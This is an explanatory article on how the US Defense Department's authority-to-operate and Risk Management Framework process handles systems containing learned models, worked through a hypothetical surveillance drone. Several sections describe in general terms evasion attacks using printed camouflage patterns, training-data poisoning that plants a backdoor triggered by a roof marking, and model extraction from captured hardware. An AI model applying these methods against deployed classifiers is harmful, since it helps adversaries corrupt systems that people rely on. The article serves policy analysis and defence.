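# Authority to operate for US military systems that contain machine learning models

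## What is an authority to operate, and why does a learned model complicate it?

An authority to operate (ATO) is a US government official's signed decision that a computer system's cybersecurity risk is acceptable and that people may use the system. The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires one for nearly every system it runs that contains a computer, from a payroll database to a drone that picks out vehicles in video. More and more of those systems contain a learned model, which is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Learned models face some attacks that ordinary software does not.

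DoD (2022) sets out the process in Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems*. Weapons, control systems and stand-alone machines need a valid authorization before they begin operations. Only technologies below the level of a whole system are exempt, and they go through a lighter process called Assess Only. The instruction's glossary uses the term "authorization to operate", but most people say "authority to operate". Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, and its chief information officer (DoD CIO) now lists some policies under the prefix DoW.

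### Who signs, and what they can decide

The authorizing official signs the authority to operate. Only government personnel can hold the role, so a contractor cannot sign for its own product. DoD prefers senior leaders from the organization that owns the mission over information technology staff, on the theory that whoever accepts the risk should also be affected by going without the system. The official may delegate most of the work to a designated representative but must make the decision personally, and can downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time.

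DoD requires authorizing officials to have "relevant expertise with the leveraged technology" and considers it when appointing them. Read literally, this means that someone who authorizes a target-recognition system containing a learned model should know something about neural networks. But the only training DoD names in its list of qualifications is a course for authorizing officials or a course on the framework.

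Four decisions are available. DoD keeps the formal definitions on a website that requires department credentials, but the names are fairly plain:

- An interim authorization to test lets a program run the system for testing, before anyone relies on it for real work.
- An ATO lets people use the system operationally.
- An ATO with conditions lets them use it subject to limits or repairs that the official lays down.
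- A denial means that they may not use it.

None of these certifies that a system is secure. A system with known vulnerabilities can receive an ATO if the official judges the remaining risk worth taking. If that risk is "High" or "Very High", the service's or agency's chief information officer must first record whether they agree.

### The seven steps and the package

The decision is the sixth of seven steps in the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which DoD adopted from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Much of the work concerns security controls, numbered safeguards from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Control SI-10, for example, covers checking inputs.

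1. Prepare: the organization assigns the key roles and states how much risk it will tolerate, and the authorizing official fixes the authorization boundary, the line around the components that the decision will cover.
2. Categorize: the system's owner rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
3. Select: the owner takes a starting set of controls to match that rating and adjusts it to the system.
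4. Implement: the owner puts the controls in place and writes down how each one works there.
5. Assess: an assessor with a suitable degree of independence checks whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome.
6. Authorize: the official weighs the risk that remains and approves or denies.
7. Monitor: the owner and the assessor keep checking the controls and recording changes, and the official revisits the decision in light of what they find.

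The official bases the decision on an authorization package, which consists of the security plan, the security assessment report, every plan of action and milestones (POA&M, a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them) and the authorization decision document. The assessment report also includes results from developmental and operational tests, so it could include evidence about a model.

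From 2007 DoD used an earlier process, the DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (DIACAP), in which an official "accredited" a system against the department's own list of controls. DoD replaced it with the RMF on 12 March 2014, adopting the NIST catalogue that civilian agencies already used. Two days later, in a companion instruction, *Cybersecurity* (2014), DoD replaced the term "information assurance" with "cybersecurity". It reissued the RMF instruction in its current form on 19 July 2022. The Department of War (2025) has since announced a five-phase construct to replace the RMF, but in August 2026 the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office still listed Instruction 8510.01 as a resource on its *Risk Management* page for teams that build AI, and still told those teams to ask who their authorizing official was.

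### How a learned model differs from written code

For a program that warns a crew when an engine runs hot, a programmer might write a line of code that sounds the alarm when the temperature goes above 110 degrees. A reviewer can read that line, compare it with the engine manual and catch the mistake if someone typed 101 instead of 110.

Nobody knows how to write such a line for "these pixels show a tank". So a developer collects images, has people label them, and runs a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the parameters, until the model's answers agree with the labels as well as they can. Write f(x; θ) for the model's answer to an input x when its parameters are θ, and y for the correct label. Training looks for the θ that makes the total error over all the examples as small as possible:

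θ* = argmin over θ of Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The code that remains is short and simple. It combines the input with the parameters, layer after layer, and outputs a label. A reviewer could check every line, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the model would misclassify a tank in snow as a shed. Any information about that is spread across the parameters, which came from the data.

A model can therefore fail even when its servers are patched, its passwords are safe and its code is correct. It can fail by accident, on a kind of input missing from its training data, or because someone deliberately caused the failure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that NIST publishes as AI 100-2, attributes this vulnerability to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. It covers only attacks that exploit that nature and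 leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity.

Two further differences matter to anyone who has to sign for such a system. The first is that the widely used learning algorithms have no formal proof of security comparable to those that some cryptographic algorithms have under stated conditions, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and such defences have a poor record. One research team designed attacks that got around 13 of them. An assessor therefore learns rather little by confirming that the developer installed a recognized defence, so somebody has to attack the model and count how often it fails.

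Learned models also differ from ordinary software in how they change. The Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide (DoD, 2025) warns that AI systems may keep changing while in operation because of new training data, added models or a new technical approach. A reviewer can compare a programmer's patch with the old code line by line, but retraining can shift every parameter at once.

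### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They treat generative models such as chatbots separately because these have additional weaknesses, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads. The three attacks below apply to models that classify or estimate, including those that recognize targets. The military examples are hypothetical because the real-world cases in the taxonomy are civilian.

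**Evasion** means changing an input so that a finished model gives a wrong answer. In the notation above, the attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ, often very small, that makes f(x + δ; θ) the output the attacker wants. Suppose an army drapes its fuel trucks in netting printed with a computed pattern, and a drone's classifier then reports buses. Unlike with ordinary camouflage, a soldier looking at the same picture would still see trucks. Researchers have done the equivalent with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition.

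To evade a model, an attacker needs control over what the sensor sees and a way to find a pattern that fools the model. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attacker) can compute the pattern directly. One who can only submit inputs and read the answers (a black-box attacker) can search for it, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An enemy will seldom get 1,000 tries at a fielded targeting model, but can instead train a substitute model and design the pattern against that, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. Real attackers may skip the mathematics. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring.

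**Poisoning** means corrupting the training data or the training process so that training produces a bad θ. Suppose a contractor buys labelled aerial photographs, and someone in the supply chain has added a few hundred in which military trucks with a certain roof marking are labelled "civilian". The finished model does well on ordinary test images. Months later, the enemy paints the marking on its missile launchers so that the model will label them civilian too. This kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. A backdoor is hard to find because the model works properly the rest of the time.

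To poison training data, an attacker must be able to insert or alter some of the examples. Controlling the labels helps, but "clean-label" attacks work without it, though they usually need more poisoned samples. A backdoor also requires control of the model's input later, to present the trigger. An attacker can also tamper with the training code or with a ready-made model from a supplier. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning is hard to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. The cases they record, against a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all involved models that kept learning from outside data after release. A military model that never retrains in the field is safer in this respect, though DoD clearly expects in the guide that some will retrain.

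**Extraction** means copying a model or recovering its training data. If a drone comes down in enemy territory, for example, an enemy laboratory could read the model's parameters from the drone's storage. It could also keep the hardware running, feed it pictures and record the answers until it can train a working imitation. Queries alone can't produce an exact copy, but an imitation that performs about as well at the same task can be good enough.

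Stealing a model usually requires query access. An attacker who has the hardware can use other methods, and researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off. A model's answers can also reveal its training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) explains that a model that is unusually confident about a sample has often been trained on it. An enemy with the captured drone might therefore work out which of the enemy's own sites the United States had already photographed. Stealing a model is often the first step in a further attack, because a copy gives the attacker white-box knowledge and unlimited time to compute the pattern for the netting.

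### The question for the authorization process

DoD is aware of all this. In the guide, DoD lists poisoned datasets and evasion attacks among the threats and insists that AI systems need assessment and authorization like any others. It is much less clear whether the authorization process covers the model itself.

The definitions are the first reason to doubt it. DoD's 2022 instruction defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of certain harms resulting from "a cyber-attack or breach within an organization's network". Hiding a truck under patterned netting breaches no network, and whether it counts as a cyber-attack is debatable. The word "integrity" is also used in two senses. When an owner categorizes a system, integrity is a property of the information inside it. Vassilev and colleagues call evasion an integrity violation, but they mean that the attacker has made the model misperform,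 which can happen while every file in the system is intact.

In its guide, DoD writes that the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage, network and services that host a model, "acts like a security wrapper". Most familiar controls concern that layer, such as who can log in, what the logs record and whether the software is patched. DoD addresses how well the AI should perform in a separate document, the Responsible AI Toolkit.

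A good wrapper is worth having, and it should help more against poisoning and theft than against evasion. To poison a model, an attacker has to get at a dataset, a supplier or a training environment. To steal one, an attacker has to get at an interface or a machine. Conventional security can guard all of these, at least in part. Evasion works through what the camera sees, and a camera that is supposed to find enemy vehicles has to look at whatever the enemy puts in front of it.

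So for each attack, we have to ask whether any of the controls that DoD requires or recommends examine the model itself, or only the software and network around it. To examine the model, a control would need to call for an attack test, in which someone tries to make the model fail, states what the attacker was able to do, and reports how often the attempt succeeded.

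## How are a system's security controls chosen and checked?

The controls on a system's list determine whether anyone has to run such a test. DoD takes its rules for compiling that list from *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022), issued by the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets minimum security standards for the government's military and intelligence systems. Since October 2023 DoD has required its organizations to use CNSSI 1253 for every system, including those that don't count as national security systems. Organizations therefore start from the same tables when they choose controls for a payroll database or a drone.

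### A drone to follow through the process

Suppose an army unit flies small surveillance drones. A model on each aircraft's onboard computer detects vehicles in the video and labels each one "truck", "bus" or "armoured vehicle". An operator on the ground sees the labels over the video. The model has 20 million parameters and was trained on 60,000 labelled images. Every month a contractor adds images from recent flights, retrains the model on a ground server and loads the new version onto 40 aircraft. In the contractor's tests, the model detects 94% of vehicles.

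The drone is invented, and its numbers here and in later sections are illustrative. For simplicity, a single authorization boundary covers the onboard computers, the ground server and the radio link between them. A real program might well divide them among separate boundaries.

### Categorization

The system's owner first lists the types of information it handles. The owner of each type then rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read it), integrity (someone improperly alters or destroys it) or availability (people who need it cannot get it). FIPS 199, the federal standard that CNSS adopts for this step, defines the ratings as low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) and high (severe or catastrophic harm).

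For the drone, the ratings might look like this:

| Type of information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and vehicle labels in flight | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Training images and their labels | Moderate | High | Low |
| The model's parameters | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Maintenance records | Low | Moderate | Low |
| The whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

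Integrity is rated high, since a commander might fire on a vehicle partly because of its label. Availability is rated only moderate, since an operator who loses the labels can still watch the video.

The system takes the highest rating in each column, so it is rated moderate-high-moderate, or M-H-M. Civilian agencies instead apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system, so they would treat the drone as high-impact. CNSS keeps the three ratings separate so that owners have fewer unnecessary controls to remove later.

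A system's owner can't lower a rating to get a shorter list of controls. The authorizing official or a representative must approve the categorization, and only then can the owner ease the requirements through tailoring, with written reasons. DoD's Tailoring Guide also recommends that owners re-examine an AI system's output at least at every reauthorization, in case it amounts to a new type of information or deserves a higher rating. For example, disclosing one sighting of a truck may be harmless, but six months of sightings might show how an ally moves its supplies.

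### Baselines, overlays and tailoring

The three ratings determine the baseline. The SP 800-53 catalogue divides its controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and system and information integrity (SI). Many controls have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in brackets. For example, AC-6 limits people to the access they need, and AC-6(9) adds a log of what privileged users do.

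CNSS builds its baselines on those in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. The *Baseline coverage heat map* on cyber.trackr.live, an unofficial reference page, lists 149 controls and enhancements in NIST's baseline for a low-impact system, 287 for a moderate one and 370 for a high one. The drone, rated M-H-M, would get between 287 and 370 of these, plus whatever CNSS adds.

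CNSS adds many entries to NIST's baselines because it assumes that military systems face hostile insiders and that skilled foreign intruders may already be inside. At low impact, NIST's baseline has 10 entries from AC-1 to AC-20, and CNSS adds more than 30. The baselines still leave out much of the catalogue. For example, AC-4, which governs where information may flow, has 30 enhancements in force, but the CNSS baselines include only one of them, at high impact.

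These baselines assume a typical general-purpose system with many users and a network connection. CNSS acknowledges that few systems match this description completely, so it provides two ways to adjust the list of controls.

An overlay is a set of changes to the baseline that experts have agreed on for a class of systems or information. Each one opens with questions that owners answer to find out whether it applies to them. Overlays exist for classified information, space platforms and systems that pass data between networks of different classification, among others. If the drone's video is classified, the owner has to apply the overlay for classified systems, because the baseline doesn't cover that case. If two overlays conflict, the authorizing official helps decide which one prevails.

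Tailoring adjusts the controls to fit a particular system. AC-11, for instance, requires a device to lock after no more than 30 minutes without use. That suits the ground server's console, but nobody sits at a screen to use a computer inside an aircraft, so the owner can remove the control there and record why. CNSS doesn't accept cost or difficulty as a reason for removing a control. If the risk is real and the owner can't implement the control, the owner may substitute a compensating control that addresses the same risk another way. Without a substitute, the gap is recorded in the security plan and the POA&M.

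During tailoring, a system owner may also add any control in the catalogue, and DoD publishes lists of suggested controls for AI systems. The authorizing official approves the finished security plan, including every addition and removal.

### Inheritance from a host

No program implements all of these controls itself. Under DoD's instruction, each program sorts its controls into three groups: common controls, which somebody else provides; system-specific controls, which the program provides; and hybrid controls, which both provide in part. For example, if the drone's ground server is in a data centre on an army base, the base already guards the doors, checks visitors and maintains backup power. The drone program inherits those controls and relies on the base's evidence that they work.

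DoD's Tailoring Guide says that a model may inherit controls in the same way from the infrastructure layer that hosts it, and that this lets the model's developers see which weaknesses assessors have already found in that layer. For example, if the ground server restricts who can log in, that restriction also protects the model's files on the server.

This saves a lot of work. But a host can pass on only protections that work for any file or program it holds. The guards at the data centre, for example, would do the same job if the server held payroll records, and their work doesn't show which pictures the model gets wrong.

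### Examine, interview, test

In a large acquisition program, years can pass between choosing the controls and checking them. DoD's *Major Capability Acquisition Pathway Integration with Risk Management Framework* gives guidance for programs that buy or modernize military equipment. The team categorizes the system and selects controls during the earliest planning phase, and contractors then break the controls into detailed specifications. The assessor's main work starts once system testing begins. Before production starts, the authorizing official decides whether to authorize the system.

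For a system with a learned model, people draw up the first list of controls before the model exists, but DoD tells teams to keep refining the list as the technology matures. It also warns that the contractor's choices may leave important concerns unaddressed if program staff don't help write the controls into the contract.

The assessor works from SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing the controls. NIST (2022) published the current edition in January 2022 and updated it in November 2023. NIST divides each control into determination statements, small claims that an assessor can check one at a time. For AC-2, which covers user accounts, one statement might be that an administrator reviews the accounts at least quarterly, the interval CNSS sets.

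The assessor has three methods:

- To **examine** is to read or inspect something, such as a policy, a network diagram or a log.
- To **interview** is to question the people who run or use the system.
- To **test** is to exercise something under set conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

The things an assessor examines or tests also vary. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on the NIST guide, lists documents, mechanisms (hardware, software or firmware safeguards), activities such as making backups, and the people involved.

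The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, a short commercial summary, explains that each determination statement then gets one of two findings. "Satisfied" means the evidence shows that the system fully meets the statement. "Other than satisfied" means the assessor found a problem or could not get enough evidence to tell. The assessor also rates how serious each failed control is, but the finding on each statement is still binary and concerns only what that statement covers.

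Here is what an assessor might do with five of the drone's controls:

| Control | What the owner has to do | What the assessor might do |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Give people and processes only the access they need | Examine the ground server's account list; ask who may change training images; log in as an ordinary user and try to change a label |
| PE-3, physical access control | Control who enters the rooms that hold the equipment | Examine the base's assessment and visitor log; interview a guard; try the server-room door without a badge |
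| SC-28, protection of information at rest | Protect stored information, usually with encryption | Examine the encryption settings; take the storage drive out of an aircraft and try to read the model's file |
| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Detect unauthorized changes to chosen software and files | Examine the list of protected files; alter one byte in a copy of the model's file and see whether the aircraft refuses to load it |
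| SI-10, information input validation | Check that chosen inputs are valid | Examine the rules for acceptable video; interview the developer who wrote them; send a frame of the wrong size and see whether the software rejects it |

These tests can resemble an attack. For example, an assessor may pull a drive out of an aircraft and try to read it, much as an enemy would. SC-28 and SI-7 also apply to the model's own file. But the assessor could carry out every test in the table without checking whether the model identifies trucks correctly. In SP 800-53A, "test" means exercising the safeguard that the control describes, so the control's wording limits what the test can reveal.

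Suppose the assessor finds that 12 accounts can change the training images although only four people need to. The assessor marks that part of AC-6 "other than satisfied" and gives the control a residual risk level, perhaps moderate, in a risk assessment report. The contractor either closes the eight surplus accounts at once or puts them on the POA&M with a date for closing them. The assessor considers the risk levels of all the non-compliant controls when making a recommendation to the authorizing official. DoD requires an assessment and a report even when a unit needs the system urgently. For now, it also requires a new authorization at least every three years.

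The procedure is sensible, but it assigns residual risk levels only to listed controls that the system fails to meet. If no listed control concerns the model's answers, the system can comply with every control even if the model mislabels half the trucks in its input, and the procedure will assign no risk level to that problem. The authorizing official can still learn about it from test results elsewhere in the package, but only if someone has run that test, and the official must then connect the result to cybersecurity risk.

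### What a vulnerability scan can find

Assessors also rely on automated scans. A scanner lists the software and versions installed on a machine and compares them with a register of known flaws. The best-known public register is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw its own number. Scanners can also look for unsafe settings, such as a service that accepts connections from anywhere.

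Suppose the drone's ground server reads video with an old version of a common software library, and a malformed file can make that version run an attacker's commands. The scanner reports the CVE entry, and an administrator installs the corrected version. The update also protects the model, because an intruder who controls the server could change the training images or copy the parameters.

DoD's Tailoring Guide makes such scans part of the first checks on an AI system and calls for new ones whenever a program adds a model. If a scan finds a high or critical vulnerability, administrators must harden the infrastructure layer, and data scientists must then retest the model in case the fix disrupted it. DoD also directs AI teams to specialized AI scanning tools, but does not yet let them replace the ordinary scanners on the host.

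A scanner that compares software versions with the CVE register cannot find a weakness that one model has learned, because the weakness has no entry there. For example, the drone's model might mistake a fuel truck under patterned netting for a bus. A CVE entry normally describes a flaw in a product that many people run, so that each of them can find the affected version and replace it. This weakness is in a set of parameters that nobody outside the program uses, and no line of code is wrong. The army also has good reason not to publish it. Next month's retraining may remove the weakness or create another one, and nobody will know which without testing the model on the netting again.

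There can be exceptions, such as a flaw in a popular machine learning library, which is an ordinary software flaw and can have an entry. A weakness in a model that a company ships inside a widely used product is also closer to the usual case. Neither exception helps with a military model trained for one job.

A clean CVE scan is good evidence about the software that loads and runs the drone's model, but hardly any evidence about what the model does with a picture. DoD therefore goes too far when it writes in the guide that identifying the appropriate CVEs helps authorizing officials reach "a full understanding of the risks and vulnerabilities in model use". Elsewhere in the guide, it more carefully calls scanning only one element of risk management.

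### Is a wrong answer a loss of integrity?

The problem begins with the ratings, before the scan. CNSS takes its definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability from federal law, which defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, including ensuring its authenticity. In the case of the truck under the netting, the camera records the scene faithfully, the video reaches the model unaltered, the model's file is the one the contractor approved, and the operator's screen shows the label the model produced. The label is wrong even though nobody has modified or destroyed any information in the system.

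An owner who follows the definitions will ask what would happen if somebody tampered with the labels. That question doesn't naturally lead the owner to consider netting, or snow, which can cause the same mistake without an enemy. The other two attacks fit the definitions better, since tampering with training images is clearly improper modification and copying the model is a loss of confidentiality.

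Integrity can reasonably be read more broadly. For an operator who needs to know what is on the road, a false label does the same damage whether an intruder typed it into a database or an enemy caused it by changing a truck's appearance. Vassilev and colleagues use the word this way. In its 2022 instruction, DoD tells owners to consider the integrity of systems as well as information, and a vehicle finder whose output an enemy can manipulate has arguably lost some integrity. The Tailoring Guide also supports this reading. It lists "Erode Model Integrity" among the threats to AI systems in use and says that models need to function as expected and designed.

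However, DoD states in the same guide that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. The authorizing official is therefore responsible for a wrong answer if it is a loss of integrity, but somebody else is responsible if it is a matter of performance. The netting seems to be both, and DoD doesn't explain in the guide how to distinguish them.

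The broader reading is better for judging harm, because the owner must then consider what happens when the labels are false for any reason. But it has limited effect on the choice of controls, because the drone's integrity rating is already high and so already brings in the controls that CNSS has attached to that rating. In the access control family, moving integrity from moderate to high adds controls on encrypted traffic, privileged commands sent over a network, the authentication of remote commands and the power of wireless antennas. All of these make it harder to interfere with the drone's computers. An owner who is worried about the netting may add further controls, but has to identify the need for them independently of the rating.

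## Does the model itself need an authorization?

The system that contains the model needs an authority to operate (ATO), but the model itself needs only a cybersecurity assessment. DoD's 2022 instruction provides a lighter process, Assess Only, for technology below the system level, which covers hardware components, software and external services. DoD's Tailoring Guide applies this process to learned models: "AI models do not need an ATO, but the actual system infrastructure layer does."

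The official who authorizes the drone accepts the risk of everything inside the authorization boundary, including the model. But the official makes one decision about the whole system and doesn't have to decide whether the model alone is acceptable.

The Assess Only requirement is binding, but the guide is advice that each service or agency may implement in its own way, so an organization could still require a separate authorization for a model. CD&I (2025), a Department of War office that develops prototypes for special operations, tells its vendors that a product inside another system may not need its own ATO unless the receiving organization asks for one.

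### Where a component ends and a system begins

The Department of the Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) gives examples of what does and doesn't need an ATO. A set of payroll applications, an office network and a tactical radio network each need one. Off-the-shelf applications and open-source software need the Assess Only process instead. An antenna or power supply that processes no information needs neither, though someone still has to check its supply chain.

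None of the army's examples is a learned model, but the drone's vehicle finder most resembles the off-the-shelf application, because it needs a computer to run it and has no user accounts or network connections of its own. A chatbot for headquarters staff would be harder to classify. The army requires an ATO for applications it considers major because of their complexity and the information in them. A chatbot service with thousands of users and a store of internal documents could well count as major, though the model inside it would still be a component.

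Where the boundary is drawn also affects how much the authorizing official learns about the model. The drone's model is inside the drone's boundary, so the evidence about it goes to the drone's official. If the drone instead sent its video to a model in another agency's data centre, DoD would require an interconnection security agreement, which describes how the two systems interact and who has authority over what. The model's test results would be in the other agency's authorization package, and the drone's official would have to ask for them.

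DoD is a little careless when it sets out the boundary. It describes a model as "consisting of an algorithm and data set", which leaves out the parameters. A reviewer who took this literally would look at the training code and the 60,000 images but skip the parameters, the 20 million numbers that determine the labels. DoD probably doesn't intend this, since it requires organizations to dispose of the model's weights, another name for parameters, when they retire a system.

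### How the evidence reaches the official

Models go through a version of Assess Only called Assess and Incorporate. A team assesses the component, then adds it to a larger system that has or is seeking an authorization. The detailed procedure is on the department's restricted website, but DoD sketches a "notional" path for AI systems in the guide:

1. The mission's owner states a need for the AI system.
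2. The host's team takes the infrastructure layer through the full RMF.
3. Meanwhile, developers build the model with the help of the Responsible AI Toolkit, and cybersecurity staff identify, tailor and assess the security requirements that apply to it.
4. The team adds the evidence about the finished model, with a recommended categorization, to the host's authorization package.
5. The security control assessor reviews the combined package.
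6. The authorizing official decides.

DoD describes the evidence in several different places in the guide. For the drone's model, it would include:

- where the model came from, including any ready-made model the contractor started with
- how the contractor trained it, including who supplied and labelled the images
- results of vulnerability and code scans
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a piece of software, such as an image-processing library and its version
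- test and evaluation results, such as the 94% detection rate
- change-management records, such as who approved each version

Records of the model's origin and training can help an assessor judge the chance that it was poisoned. The bill of materials helps identify flawed software libraries, but it could be identical for two models even if only one of them recognizes trucks. Only test results could show how patterned netting affects the model's output, and DoD doesn't require in these passages that the tests include an attack.

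The Department of Defense comes closer to asking for one in *Software Acquisition Pathway Integration with Risk Management Framework*, its guidance for programs that deliver software in short cycles. It describes Assess Only as a due-diligence review of the software's function, environment, quality control and data, and it expects results from hands-on adversarial testing. But the review's stated purpose is to keep new software from weakening the system that hosts it. A tester could serve that purpose by trying to break into the ground server through the model's software, without testing whether the model can recognize a truck.

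DoD sets no pass mark for a model. It tells developers to agree with the authorizing official on what to confirm at each "control gate", a checkpoint between stages, and acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on which criteria are sufficient. The official could therefore ask for an attack test at one of these gates, but might accept the 94% if they don't know about evasion. If a system lacks enough evidence to support a decision, DoD requires the team to list the deficiencies in the POA&M and allows only an ATO with conditions.

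The rules for conventional flaws are firmer. CD&I tells vendors that an open critical or high finding will prevent an ATO, and gives them 21 days to fix a critical finding and 30 days to fix a high one. DoD's guide is more lenient and lets an official justify deploying an AI system with such a finding. In both cases, the severity level means someone has to fix the flaw or justify leaving it open. No scanner reports a weakness to netting, so it would have no severity level unless a person assigned one.

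### Cloud services, edge devices and weapons

The host's authorization depends on where the model runs, but the model takes the Assess Only route in every case that DoD describes:

| Where the model runs | How the host gets its authorization | Where the model's evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's own server | Full RMF | The server's package |
| A cloud service | The department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide | The cloud infrastructure's package |
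| A mix of public and private cloud | The authorizing official assembles a package and can build on an existing provisional authorization | The infrastructure's package |
| An edge device, a small computer near the sensor | Full RMF if it counts as a system, Assess Only if it counts as a component | The device's own package, or the package that holds the device's assessment |
| A weapon, including an autonomous vehicle | Full RMF, plus the department's requirements for control systems and its directive on autonomy in weapons | The weapon's package |

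When a system runs on a commercial cloud service, part of the authorization work is often already complete. If the service has passed FedRAMP, the government-wide program for approving cloud services, DoD accepts it for public information. For controlled unclassified information, the service must also meet additional DoD-specific controls. All of this evidence concerns the provider's service, not the model that the drone program uploads to it.

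A model on an edge device can be a component of a component. The army could treat the drone's onboard computer, for example, as part of a larger battlefield network. Neither the computer nor the model would then have its own ATO. The evidence about both would go to the official responsible for the network, who might have hundreds of other components to consider.

DoD makes no exception for models in weapons. The same rule on authorization applies to a model that selects targets and one that sorts maintenance records, although the weapon that contains the targeting model has to satisfy additional rules.

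### Adding or replacing a model

DoD expects that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization. Cybersecurity staff must still check that the model won't introduce unacceptable risk, and the team should scan it and add the evidence to the package. The authorizing official makes the final decision. DoD writes that the system should need a new authorization if its "risk posture" (its overall exposure to risk) changes, but doesn't explain how to tell whether a new model has changed it.

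Suppose the army replaces the drone's vehicle finder with another supplier's model that does the same job. The source, the training data and perhaps the libraries differ, so the team has to assess the new model, but the official may well leave the ATO in place. Now suppose the army adds a second model that recommends which vehicle to strike. The system then produces a new kind of information, and a wrong answer could do much more harm. The owner should revisit the categorization, and the official has good reason to demand a new authorization.

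The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Risk Management Framework (RMF) for Department of Air Force Information Technology (IT)* (2025) lets a security manager approve new software immediately if, after reviewing test results, the manager concludes that it won't raise the system's risk profile. If it might, the authorizing official must approve it first. The team then has 30 days to either add the software to the authorization package or permanently remove it.

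These rules suit an ordinary program that stays in use for years, but the drone's contractor replaces the model every month. If the laboratory flew the drones and treated each version as a separate piece of software, some versions could be used and replaced without appearing in the package. The laboratory presumably didn't intend this, since its example of the exception is software that a team tries and then rejects.

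Organizations can also reuse a model for different missions. DoD wants them to store models in secure catalogues where others can find them and adapt them to new tasks. DoD tells organizations to check that another organization's evidence about an AI system fits the new use before they rely on it. For example, a detection rate measured on desert roads is weak evidence of how well a model will detect objects at a port in winter.

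### Retraining the drone's model

It is unclear whether a retrained model counts as a new model. DoD tells organizations to define, before a system goes into operation, the conditions for retraining its model, and notes that the point at which a model stops learning affects how it can be attacked. But DoD doesn't say in the guide whether each retraining requires another Assess Only review.

Suppose that in May the contractor adds 2,000 images and retrains version 7 of the drone's model to produce version 8. All 20 million parameters change, while the software libraries and onboard computers stay the same. A careful team might update the package like this:

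| Part of the package | What changes for version 8 |
|---|---|
| Security plan | The version number, and anything about the system that works differently |
| Training record | The source of the 2,000 images and the people who labelled them |
| Software bill of materials | The model's version, but none of the libraries |
| Scan results | New scans of the software that comes with version 8 |
| Test results | The new detection rate, say 95% |
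| POA&M | Any new weakness |
| Authorization decision | Nothing, unless the official decides that the risk posture has changed |

The assessor doesn't need to retest anything that retraining leaves unchanged, such as the server-room door, the account permissions and the encryption on the aircraft's storage drive. But the integrity check on the model's file needs a new reference value, because otherwise the aircraft would reject version 8 as an unauthorized change.

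Skipping the other tests saves a lot of work and weakens security very little. If every retraining required a new authorization, the program would need 12 a year, and the official would spend much of the review time rechecking door and account controls that hadn't changed. The contractor would probably retrain less often, and the model would become outdated as the enemy's vehicles changed.

The result of an attack test, by contrast, applies only to the version tested. If version 7 mislabelled 30 of 100 pictures of fuel trucks under patterned netting, version 8 might mislabel 10 or 80, even if it does better on ordinary pictures. DoD doesn't tell the team to repeat the test, so the official may never learn that the risk posture has changed. The old result could stay in the package after every aircraft has stopped using version 7.

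The equipment that produces the models gets closer scrutiny than each new model. DoD requires an authorization for the environment where developers train a model, which here is the ground server. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, also tells organizations to treat the automated pipelines that build and deliver software as critical infrastructure, with its own authorization and monitoring. If the contractor automated the monthly retraining, that pipeline would probably fall under this rule. The department also assigns its research and engineering chief to write guidance on machine learning in software, which could change how organizations handle the models.

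### Who answers for a wrong label?

DoD expects authorizing officials to consider a model's performance figures but not to be responsible for its performance, so an official may not be accountable if a drone's model misidentifies a truck as a bus.

This division of labour can be sensible. An authorizing official doesn't certify a radio's range either. Whether a 94% detection rate is good enough depends on the mission, and testers and commanders are better placed to judge that. The same rate might be enough for counting traffic but far too low for choosing targets. DoD still requires acquisition programs to send cybersecurity test results to the authorizing official, and expects the official to tell operators about the potential impact of remaining risks. The drone's official could warn operators not to trust the labels on vehicles under netting, while leaving it to the contractor to improve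 the model.

The arrangement works less well for attacks. Suppose the contractor's test set contains 1,000 vehicles, none of them under patterned netting, and the model detects 940. The 94% detection rate is accurate, but the official can't use it to judge how well the model detects vehicles under netting. Because the netting is a matter of both security and performance, the test team and the cybersecurity staff could each reasonably leave it to the other. The attack test may never happen unless somebody assigns it to one of them.

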